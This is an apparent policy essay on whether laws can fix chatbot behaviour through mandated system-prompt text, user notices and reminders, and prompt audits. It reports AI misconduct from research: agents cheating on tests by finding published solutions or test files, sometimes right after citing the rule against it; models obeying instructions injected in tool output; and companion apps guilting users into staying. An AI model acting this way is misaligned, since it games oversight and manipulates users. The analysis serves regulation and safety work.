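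Adding a sentence to the system prompt that asked for consistency with earlier behavior raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0% to between 91% and 98% for the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models. When the earlier decisions were safe, the same sentence led to unsafe choices in at most 8% of cases for any model. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible, so they might do better in normal use.

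A company could add a sentence like that for innocent reasons, perhaps to keep a chatbot in character, and an inspector reading the prompt probably wouldn't object. The experiment didn't test whether a safety instruction would counteract the sentence. But it shows that the effect of one line can depend on the rest of the prompt and the conversation so far, so testing a required sentence by itself would not be enough.

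### Long rulebooks

Putting a whole statute into a prompt would create another difficulty, because the model would have to apply many rules at once. California's SB 1119 lists 14 kinds of behavior to prevent and New York's law lists 12 features, with exceptions and definitions attached. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply rulebooks of roughly this size. They wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and paired each with three sets of rules, averaging about 20 rules per set. A model had to name every rule that the conversation broke.

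GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when each rule could be judged separately. It succeeded in 35.3% of cases when some rules created exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and in 12.9% when the rules also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text.

An exact match is a demanding standard, because a model that judges each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently, gets the whole list right in only $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, of cases. So GPT-5.5 may be quite good at judging individual simple rules. The lower score with exceptions is more relevant to legislation, because statutes contain many exceptions. For example, a law might prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human but allow it to play Abraham Lincoln if a student asks.

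Zhang and colleagues measured how well models recognize violations, not how well they obey. A chatbot might avoid flattery without being able to identify every flattering sentence in someone else's transcript. But filters and automated auditors do need to recognize violations. A regulator who dropped required text and instead used an AI model to grade chatbots against the full statute would face the same weakness in recognizing violations.

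### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files, often for dozens of steps without supervision. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how well a written rule restrains agents. They tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles, and the agents used tools an average of about 56 times per attempt. Agents could cheat by looking up a published solution or finding the answer in the files that ran the test.

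The researchers ran every puzzle under three system prompts. The first had no rule about cheating. The second told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and named some forbidden shortcuts. The third said that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions in more detail and threatened automatic failure. Agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of puzzles under the first prompt, 18.6% under the second and 8.5% under the third. The third prompt added both detail and threats, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

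This is good evidence that written instructions can work. The rule had almost no downside, and agents solved more puzzles honestly with it than without it. But agents still tried to cheat in 8.5% of tasks, which is a high rate for a prohibition that the prompt states in such detail. If the risk were spread evenly over 56 tool uses per task, that would be about one attempt in 630 steps, so an agent can follow a rule at nearly every step and still break it in one task out of twelve.

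The remaining cheating also took a different form. Cases of searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25 between the first prompt and the last, while cases of looking for answers in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't searched the files before began doing so, although the severe prompt prohibited it. In seven cases under that prompt, an agent referred to the rule and then broke it. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend such prompts as a first layer of protection, along with changes to the environment such as disconnecting the agent from the internet.

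Agents also read a lot of text that neither the company nor the user wrote. McCauley and colleagues tested whether instructions hidden in a tool's output could override the user's request. On average, models followed the user in 69.6% of these cases, compared with following the system prompt in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with the user. A model that did well on one kind of conflict didn't necessarily do well on the other. If the homework chatbot fetches worksheets from the web, testing it only with disobedient students would miss the risk of instructions hidden in the worksheets.

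### Whether one wording works on every model

A statute that dictated the text of a prompt would apply the same words to every model on the market. The cheating experiment is one of the better tests of that approach, because it gave all 22 models the same rules. The table shows, for some of those models, the share of puzzles on which each tried to cheat.

| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Severe rule |
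|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 21.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | Excluded | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated the most without a rule and never cheated under the severe one. Grok 4.20 barely improved, and Qwen3 Coder Next didn't improve at all. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each prompt, and the researchers estimate that differences of up to four puzzles, or about 17 percentage points, could be due to chance. The apparent rise for Gemini 3 Flash under the plain rule is larger than that, but it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gap between Opus and Grok is still too large to dismiss as chance.

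Other experiments also found that targeted instructions work better on some models than on others. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote instructions meant to stop models from deferring to users' stored beliefs, including one that they refined automatically based on models' failures. The best of these helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still flattered users at high rates. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, more forceful wording improved compliance in only some models, and its effect also depended on how a conflicting instruction reached the model.

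The same word can have opposite effects on different models. When Misra and colleagues added "explicit" to a teenager's request for a film, five models became more careful, but Gemini 3 Flash's rate of inappropriate answers rose by more than 57 points. It presumably treated the word as a description of what the user wanted. The word was in the user's message, not in an instruction, but a required sentence full of terms such as "sexually explicit" might also affect models in different ways.

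Simple statements of fact work more consistently across models. Telling a model that it was talking to a child improved all 13 models in one study and all 32 in another. The gains varied, and the weakest models with the age line still scored more than a point below the best on the five-point scale. A law that required companies to tell the model when a user is a minor would have stronger evidence behind it than one that prescribed a paragraph on how to treat minors.

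A wording can also stop working when the model changes. Guo and colleagues tried several extra safeguards on GPT-5 mini, including repeating the company's instruction after the user's message and adding a reminder about which instructions take priority. Most of the safeguards helped the original model, but they helped the retrained version less, and some made it worse. Herlin found that the newer GPT-5.4 scored lower on child safety than GPT-5.2. The homework company could keep the exact sentence the law requires and still see its chatbot get worse because the supplier had updated the model.

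Results also vary by language. When Arif and colleagues translated children's questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, answers in Urdu scored significantly lower than answers in English, while answers in Hindi did not differ significantly overall. These tests didn't include the line about the child's age, but they suggest that a regulator who tested an English sentence on English conversations would know little about how it protects a student who writes in Urdu.

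Neumann and colleagues say nobody should standardize a wording until it has proved robust across systems. That condition is therefore hard to meet for anything much more complicated than the user's age. A legislature could instead require a purpose, such as telling the model how to respond to suicidal thoughts, and let each company find words that work on its own model. The company would then have to test those words, which is realistic for some small firms. KORA says its free benchmark should take less than an hour to set up. It describes how a company called Pebble rewrote its system prompt, reran the benchmark to check the changes, and switched to another model supplier partly because of the results.

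## Do mandated notices and warnings change what people and companies do?

Ordinary interface code can show a notice every time, so a notice mandate avoids the problem of models that don't follow their instructions. The homework company could put "You are talking to an AI, not a person" at the top of every chat. But the notice reduces harm only if someone behaves differently because of it.

The student might read the notice and rely on the chatbot less, or the company might redesign the chatbot because it doesn't like what it has to display. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two possibilities for calorie counts on menus. For the count to change what a diner orders, the diner has to notice it, learn something new from it, and be able and willing to choose a lighter dish.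 A restaurant may also change a recipe or drop a dish because the count looks bad.

The diner's route loses people at every step. After England made calorie counts compulsory, 31.8% of customers in a large survey noticed them, according to the University of Exeter's *Study evaluates impact of mandatory calorie labelling in bars, cafes and restaurants*. Suppose that half of those customers learned something new, that a third of that half switched dishes, and that each switch saved 200 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels). The average saving per customer would be

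$$0.318 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times 200 \approx 11 \text{ kcal}$$

Every number after the first is invented, but together they illustrate how a notice can work well for a few people while barely changing the average.

### The argument that disclosure doesn't work

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, doubt that readers complete these steps often enough to justify the effort. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they examined laws that require a company or professional to give people standard information so that they can decide better. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. After surveying the research, they concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose", and that its costs generally exceed its benefits even where it seems to succeed.

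Their explanation is that too many people have to do their part. Legislators have to pick a problem that information could solve and specify the right information. The company has to interpret the rule, gather the facts and present them clearly, although it may prefer that nobody reads them. Then the reader has to find the disclosure, understand it and use it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider collect discouraging evidence about readers. Fewer than 1% of patients in one survey knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. In another study, most participants had some college education, but 40% couldn't solve a basic probability problem or turn a percentage into a proportion.

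Simpler forms would fix only part of this, because people encounter so many disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem and illustrate it with a fictional man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he comes across in a day. He starts with the warnings on his medication and toaster cord, and by evening he falls asleep over his mortgage papers.

*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes a mortgage form, designed by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that did well in experiments. But borrowers receive at least 50 forms at a closing, and no single agency has the authority to reduce that number. Each lawmaker adds a disclosure without considering how much attention it takes away from the others. Similarly, a student might have to get past a cookie banner, an age check, terms of service and a warning that companion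 chatbots may not suit some minors before seeing the notice that the tutor is an AI.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure displaces better regulation. It appeals to legislators of every ideology, and companies would rather disclose than face other rules, so a notice requirement can pass easily and leave the original problem in place. Several of the state chatbot laws combine notices with other duties, so this concern applies less to them than to a law that requires only a notice.

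Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't claim that information never helps, and much of their evidence concerns long, technical documents meant to help people with hard decisions. "You are talking to an AI, not a person" is nine words long and requires no arithmetic, so poor literacy and overloaded forms matter much less. Short warnings on everyday products are a fairer comparison with a chatbot notice, and researchers have tested some of them in randomized trials.

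### Cigarette packs

Cigarette packs in many countries carry photographs of diseased lungs, throats or feet. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a four-week trial of such pictures with adult smokers in California and North Carolina. According to the summary in *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, smokers with pictures on their packs were more likely to try to quit than those with text-only warnings, and thought more about the harms of smoking.

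A longer trial found that thinking about quitting didn't necessarily reduce smoking. For *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who weren't ready to quit. For three months the smokers bought cigarettes in their usual US packs, in plain packs, or in packs with Australian images such as a gangrenous foot. Smokers who got the images thought about quitting more often. Their scores on a four-point scale rose by as much as 0.60, compared with 0.34 for smokers with the usual packs.

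After three months, however, 5.5% of the smokers with graphic packs had gone 30 days without a cigarette, against 4.7% of those with the usual packs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were smoking about two fewer cigarettes a day than at the start. The pictures reduced smoking by an estimated further 0.2 cigarettes a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 fewer to 1.3 more, so a modest benefit is possible. The trial may also understate the effect, since only about 60% of the smokers given graphic packs got more than half of their cigarettes from them.

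Country-level evidence is also mixed. A review of nearly three dozen international studies found that smokers made more attempts to quit and smoked less after governments strengthened pack warnings, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Review of multiple studies finds graphic cigarette pack warnings linked to reductions* (2016). Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that linked graphic warnings to less smoking and a 60-country analysis that found no such link. Governments often raise tobacco taxes or restrict smoking in the same years that they strengthen warnings, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings.

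Plain-text warnings are more like a chatbot notice than graphic warnings are, and they have done worse. Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, randomly assigned 1,029 adults to see mock packages with graphic warnings, packages with the existing text warnings, or no packages. Over three weeks, participants reported how often they tried to quit, put out a cigarillo early or decided not to have one.

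By the end, about 40% of people in the graphic group reported a recent attempt to quit, compared with about 30% in each of the other two groups. But the graphic group had also started higher, at 24% compared with 16% for people who saw no warnings, and the increase didn't differ significantly between those two groups. Goldstein and colleagues nonetheless present the final difference as evidence that graphic warnings work. The pictures had a clearer effect on how often people decided not to smoke. The text warnings had no detectable benefit over no warning on any of these measures.

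Participants already saw warnings on real cigar packages most of the time, so the text group was mainly seeing a familiar message more often. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they are told again that the chatbot is an AI.

Repetition can also weaken a warning. A study of thousands of smokers in Australia, Canada and the UK, included in the systematic review of graphic warnings, found that both graphic and text warnings lost some of their effect over time, although Canada's held up better than the UK's. The text of US cigarette warnings has not changed since 1984. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that wants stronger warnings, notes that a pack-a-day smoker could see them more than 7,000 times a year.

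### Calorie counts

The evidence on calorie labels is stronger, but the effect is small. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants. It was done for Cochrane, an organization known for strict reviews of health evidence. For a 600 kcal meal, labels led people to select about 11 kcal less (1.8%; 95% confidence interval 6 to 15 kcal). Clarke and colleagues rate this as high-certainty evidence.

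Clarke and colleagues also found that people ate about 35 kcal (5.9%) less, but this estimate is much less certain because it comes mostly from short laboratory studies. An 11 kcal reduction is roughly a bite of bread, but they argue that it could still matter for public health if it applied to millions of meals.

Since April 2022, food businesses in England with at least 250 employees have had to display calories on menus. Kalbus and colleagues followed the purchases of a panel of about 7,500 people and compared England with Scotland and Wales, where the law didn't apply. They found no evidence that the law reduced the calories people bought away from home. Researchers in the Exeter study surveyed more than 6,500 customers at 330 outlets and also found no meaningful fall in the calories customers bought or ate.

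The English evidence contradicts the Cochrane review less sharply than it might seem to. Kalbus and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 96 kcal per person per week, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 471 to an increase of 280. For someone who buys five meals out each week, the Cochrane estimate predicts a weekly reduction of only 55 kcal, which the English study couldn't reliably distinguish from zero.

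The effect of calorie labels can also fade. *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks*, a discussion of whether to extend these labels to alcohol, describes a US fast-food chain where customers bought 60 kcal less per transaction right after the labels appeared. Within a year the reduction had shrunk to 23 kcal.

Telling diners what a calorie number means may help. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, a review of food policies, reports a meta-analysis in which calorie numbers alone reduced the calories people selected by 31 kcal, which was not statistically significant. When menus added context or interpretation, the reduction was 67 kcal, which was significant. Context doesn't guarantee a reduction, though, since English menus must also state that adults need around 2,000 kcal a day. A bare notice that a chatbot is an AI resembles a calorie number without context,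 because the student has to work out why it matters.

### Boxed warnings on antidepressants

A warning can have a large effect in the wrong direction. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. In 2005 it added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about children and adolescents, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely.

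In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings, 11 of which met their standards for research design. According to a summary in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%. Suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose abruptly. Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to replace the boxed warning with a routine one.

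Only one study examined whether doctors monitored their patients more, according to the medical news publisher HMP Global Learning Network. So after two decades, there is considerable evidence about unintended effects but almost none about the intended benefit.

Researchers dispute whether the warnings caused the deaths. A randomized experiment wasn't possible, so the studies compare trends before and after the warnings. Many other things affect suicide rates, and poisonings are an imperfect measure of suicide attempts because they include accidents and leave out other methods. The fall in treatment is easier to attribute to the warnings, since an official statement that a drug may be dangerous would naturally make doctors reluctant to prescribe it.

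These estimates are far larger than those for cigarettes or calories, and the circumstances probably explain much of the difference. The warning gave doctors and parents new information about a frightening risk, and they could easily act on it by not starting the drug. But avoiding the drug was safe only if the patient got other care. A chatbot warning could create the same problem if it frightened a suicidal student, who closed the chat and then talked to nobody.

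### When companies change the product

A disclosure that no customer reads could still work if companies dislike what they have to disclose and change it. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, makes this argument in *Defending Disclosure*, his reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review. For example, a company has to measure its greenhouse gas emissions before it can report them, and measuring them may lead managers to look for savings. Orts also cites fuel economy figures for cars and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. He doesn't estimate the size of these effects, and he accepts that disclosure doesn't always bring improvement.

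The effect of calorie labels on what companies serve has so far been disappointing too. Hughes, in *Has mandatory calorie labelling worked?*, describes a study of menus from 78 large food operators in September 2021 and September 2022, several months before and after England's law took effect. Hughes calls the impact on the calorie content of meals "underwhelming". One year may be too short for some companies to change their recipes, but others had known for months that the law was coming.

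Trans fat, an industrial fat that raises the risk of heart disease, is a more encouraging example. US food labels have had to list it since 2006, and many manufacturers changed their recipes around that time. The label wasn't the only cause, since lawsuits, bad publicity and local bans also gave them reason to change. But it gave each company a clear goal, because a manufacturer that removed nearly all the trans fat from a cookie could print a zero on the packet, and substitutes were available.

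California's Proposition 65 creates a similar incentive. Businesses must warn people about significant exposures to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, but a company that reduces the chemical below the threshold can drop the warning. Many companies instead keep the chemical and post the warning, which costs them very little if customers have learned to ignore it.

In both cases, the company can improve what it has to display by improving the product. The standard AI notice gives companies almost no incentive to do so, because a careful AI tutor and a manipulative AI companion display the same nine words, and making either product safer would not remove them.

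The rules in California and the EU are partial exceptions, because they don't require a notice for adults when it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI. A company could avoid the notice by changing its design, such as by replacing a human name and photograph with a cartoon robot. But the notice costs so little that few companies would redesign a popular character to avoid it.

Other disclosures about chatbots could put more pressure on companies. If the homework company had to publish how often its tutor gave the crisis number in a standard test, a school district could compare the tutor's 962 out of 1,000 with a competitor's 991. The company could raise its number by fixing the tutor. The count of crisis referrals that California requires doesn't allow this comparison, because it isn't a rate.

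### Labels on AI-written messages

Experiments on AI disclosure have mostly studied persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount an argument when they know that an AI wrote it. The researchers had GPT-4o write messages in favor of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

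Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. On average, the messages moved their ratings by 9.74 points. The difference between the groups with and without an AI label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. So if the label reduced persuasion, the reduction was probably less than two points, or about a fifth of the message's effect. The labels also made no significant difference to whether participants thought the message was accurate or intended to share it.

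About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI was the author. The label therefore told many participants something they wouldn't otherwise have known, yet they were just as persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages were convincing because they relied on evidence and logic, which readers can find credible whoever the author is.

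A label might matter more for a message that relied on a personal story, since an AI has no childhood or family to describe. The experiment took place in mid-2024 and used the phrase "expert AI model", which may have added some authority. Older participants reacted about three points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

Results from other studies differ on how much labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Researchers who tailored messages to readers' personalities found that disclosure made little difference.

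Labels meant to make people judge AI text more carefully can even mislead them. The Debrief, a science news site, reports on a study in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

In these experiments, people read a short text by an author they don't know and give their opinion on a topic such as college sports. The law is meant to change an attachment, and someone who has talked to the same companion for six months has much more than a label to judge it by. The results make it less likely that knowing a speaker is an AI will automatically weaken its influence, but they don't measure the effect of a reminder during a relationship.

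### Reminders that a companion isn't human

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, made the best-known argument against these reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They drew on other people's research about chatbot relationships and did not run a trial of reminders.

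They first argue that reminders address a mistake most of these users aren't making. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary of the paper, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, multiple studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions aren't human and form strong attachments anyway. This matches what Data & Society's researchers heard from their participants.

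Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment to it. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so they believe it won't judge them or tell the whole school. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo says decades of research show that sharing intimate details makes people feel closer to the listener. A reminder might therefore encourage a student to confide more and become more attached.

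This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers have studied the links between a chatbot's nonhuman status, confiding and attachment, but that doesn't establish that a pop-up triggers the whole sequence. The two arguments are also in some tension. If users already know that the companion is a machine, the reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with secrets. It could still affect them by bringing the fact back to mind, but that might equally make them more cautious.

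A third concern is that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could distress them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a later study of companion users, one participant was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That participant already knew they were talking to an AI, and a reminder might interrupt the comfort and draw attention to the loneliness.

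They also warn that reminders could contribute to suicide in extreme cases, if a user wants to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. Their evidence includes the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a desire of this kind. The message is a reason to word reminders carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused or worsened the desire. The probability of such a death is unknown and presumably very low, but it could still be important with millions of users.

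Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders, which they think may be useful in some contexts and less harmful when the conversation isn't emotional. They call for research on wording and timing.

One argument from supporters of reminders is that some users don't know what they are talking to. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". A notice gives such a child new information if the child can read or hear it and understands what an AI is. Research on chatbot relationships usually studies adults who sought out a companion, so its findings may not apply to young children with AI toys.

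People can also know a fact without keeping it in mind. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, describe the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot, in which people attribute feelings to a machine they know is a machine. A reminder might briefly interrupt that habit. Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who uses chatbots, told The State News (*AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand*, 2026) that a chat can be immersive enough to feel authentic. But he expected a reminder to make him "feel miserable" and lonelier than before, so his account supports both the case for reminders and the case against them.

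The State News also notes that a health advisory from the American Psychological Association encourages developers to include regular reminders. Frei and Sparzynski accept that a simple notice is not enough, but say that fixed schedules like New York's provide "a distinct baseline". A fixed schedule is easier to check than a rule to remind users only at suitable moments, because an inspector can time the reminders without having to judge what was suitable.

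They favor fuller wording and discuss a North Carolina bill that would require companies to explain that an AI companion is a statistical model that imitates conversation and doesn't feel love or lust. This explanation would add the kind of context that seemed to help with calorie labels. It would also contradict what some companions tell their users every day, which might make it either more useful or more painful to read.

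The two pairs of researchers disagree most directly about timing. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, which could keep users informed while preserving the benefits of humanlike interaction. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder may do the most harm when a lonely user seeks support. Both pairs could be right if reminders during intimate conversations make most people less dependent but seriously harm a few.

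A trial could settle much of this, but the nearest available one didn't test reminders. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a 21-day trial that assigned 183 participants either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

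In the study, people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. If a reminder made a companion seem less human, it might weaken those effects. However, the researchers didn't randomly vary how human the chatbot seemed, so something else about these users could explain the pattern. The effects also weren't necessarily harmful, so weakening them might take away a benefit. And three weeks with an assigned chatbot can't reproduce a relationship that someone has chosen and kept up for a year.

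### A reminder every three hours

Notices on other products have had more effect under certain conditions, and a reminder every three hours meets only some of them.

| Condition | Evidence elsewhere | Three-hour chatbot reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People notice it | Fewer than a third of customers noticed England's calorie labels | Likely, because code can place it in the middle of the chat |
| It tells them something new | Antidepressant warnings told doctors and parents about a possible danger | Unlikely for most adults with companions; more likely for young children |
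| It explains what the fact means | Menus with context reduced calories more than bare numbers did | Not if it states only that the chatbot isn't human |
| People can easily act on it | Diners can order another dish | Closing the chat is easy, but finding a person to talk to may not be |
| It keeps its force when repeated | Cigarette and calorie labels partly wore out | Doubtful if the wording never changes |
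| A better product improves the disclosure | Manufacturers could reduce the trans fat figure to zero | No, because safe and unsafe companions carry the same reminder |

The reminder best meets the condition that people notice it, which is also the easiest condition for a regulator to check. California's version for minors is better than New York's at giving people something to do, because it also suggests taking a break. A company could measure the effect of that suggestion by counting how many users log off.

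When a user then tries to leave, the chatbot itself may pressure them to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, that significantly increased engagement. If a required pop-up suggests a break and the companion replies that it will be lonely, the reply, which the law doesn't regulate, will influence the user more than the pop-up.

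The three-hour interval also determines who gets the reminder. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would see New York's opening notice up to 365 times a year but never the three-hour reminder. Many of the people who talk long enough to see it are probably among the most attached users, who are the most likely to know already that the companion is an AI and perhaps the most likely to find the reminder painful. The repeated reminder therefore goes mainly to the group that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect it to help least.

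A legislature could keep the notice at the start, which costs companies little and protects people who are mistaken, and require a trial before fixing the schedule and wording of later reminders. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference on their 100-point scale. A large companion platform could recruit that many quickly and compare a bare reminder, a fuller explanation, a suggestion to contact a friend, and no reminder. The trial would have to measure loneliness and distress as well as hours of use, and independent researchers would need the power to stop it if one version was hurting people. Detecting rare harms, such as suicidal thoughts provoked by a reminder, would require a much larger trial.

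## Can a regulator check which instructions are running?

A regulator can check a three-hour reminder by opening the chatbot and waiting. A system prompt is harder to check because the company's software assembles it on a server, and the student sees only the reply. If a state required the homework company to include the self-harm sentence, an official could ask for the prompt, test the chatbot from outside, demand cryptographic evidence from the server, or send an inspector. A dishonest company would have many ways to evade the simpler checks.

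### What a published prompt proves

If the homework company hands over a prompt, the official can't tell from the document alone whether that prompt is the one running. The company may be using a different version, or giving some students another prompt as an experiment. The document also covers only one layer of the prompt stack on one date.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the account that xAI's chatbot Grok uses to answer posts on the social network X. Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users spotted the problem and xAI fixed it within hours, according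 to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, but the company didn't explain how an unauthorized person had got such access.

IT-Online reports that the change had bypassed xAI's normal review of prompt edits. xAI promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and record each change to it. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* called this last step the interesting part of the apology.

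xAI had favored openness before. After an earlier incident in February 2025, when an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." Users, he argued, should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompts not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). A reader of the public prompts would naturally have blamed that instruction for the posts.

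xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code had brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the prompt and identified three lines as the main culprits. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", which an official reading the prompt might well have approved.

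The software developer Simon Willison then checked the history of Grok's published prompts. His post *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that the "tell it like it is" line did not appear anywhere in it. Either xAI's explanation is right and the harmful text was missing from the repository that was supposed to let the public review every change, or the explanation is wrong and the repository gave no one a way to refute it.

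This was probably carelessness, since xAI volunteered the missing line. Its staff updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended software that would publish each prompt automatically when it went into use. Such software would have helped with ordinary edits, but it might still have missed the July failure if it copied only the main prompt file, because the old instructions came in through a different part of the code.

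The repository was still useful in other cases. On July 15, xAI announced a fix for Grok's habit of searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact line the company had added. But a company that publishes its prompts voluntarily can also stop. As of September 2026, xAI's public code page showed that the prompt repository was last updated on November 18, 2025, although the company had released Grok 4.6 in August, according to xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*. It is much more likely that xAI had stopped publishing new prompts than that it was running new models on old ones.

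Few other companies publish anything to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found in November 2025 that only two of eight leading developers, Anthropic and xAI, shared their main chatbots' prompts. By 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that did so.

Even a dated history of prompts can mislead, because the dates can be faked. Willison had an AI tool convert Anthropic's prompt archive into a GitHub-style change history, with a fake date on each change, to make the prompts easier to compare. He disclosed this, but a company under investigation could invent dates in secret.

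A regulator can prevent backdating with a hash, which is a short code calculated from a text. Changing one comma produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly write a second text with the same code. The homework company would send the regulator a hash each time it changed its prompt and keep the prompt secret. In a later dispute, it would have to produce a text that matched the code. The regulator would then know that the text existed when the company sent the hash, but not whether the chatbot was using it.

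### How many test conversations are enough

A black-box test examines the running product, so the tester does not need to establish which document is genuine. Such a test is often the best evidence of compliance with a mandate on behavior. A regulator can calculate how the test's strength depends on the number of conversations.

To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the regulator needs enough tests that a chatbot failing 1% of the time would pass all $n$ of them no more than 5% of the time:

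$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The answer is therefore 299 conversations without a failure. Each tenfold improvement in the rate requires about ten times as many tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures per day at that rate, among a million relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
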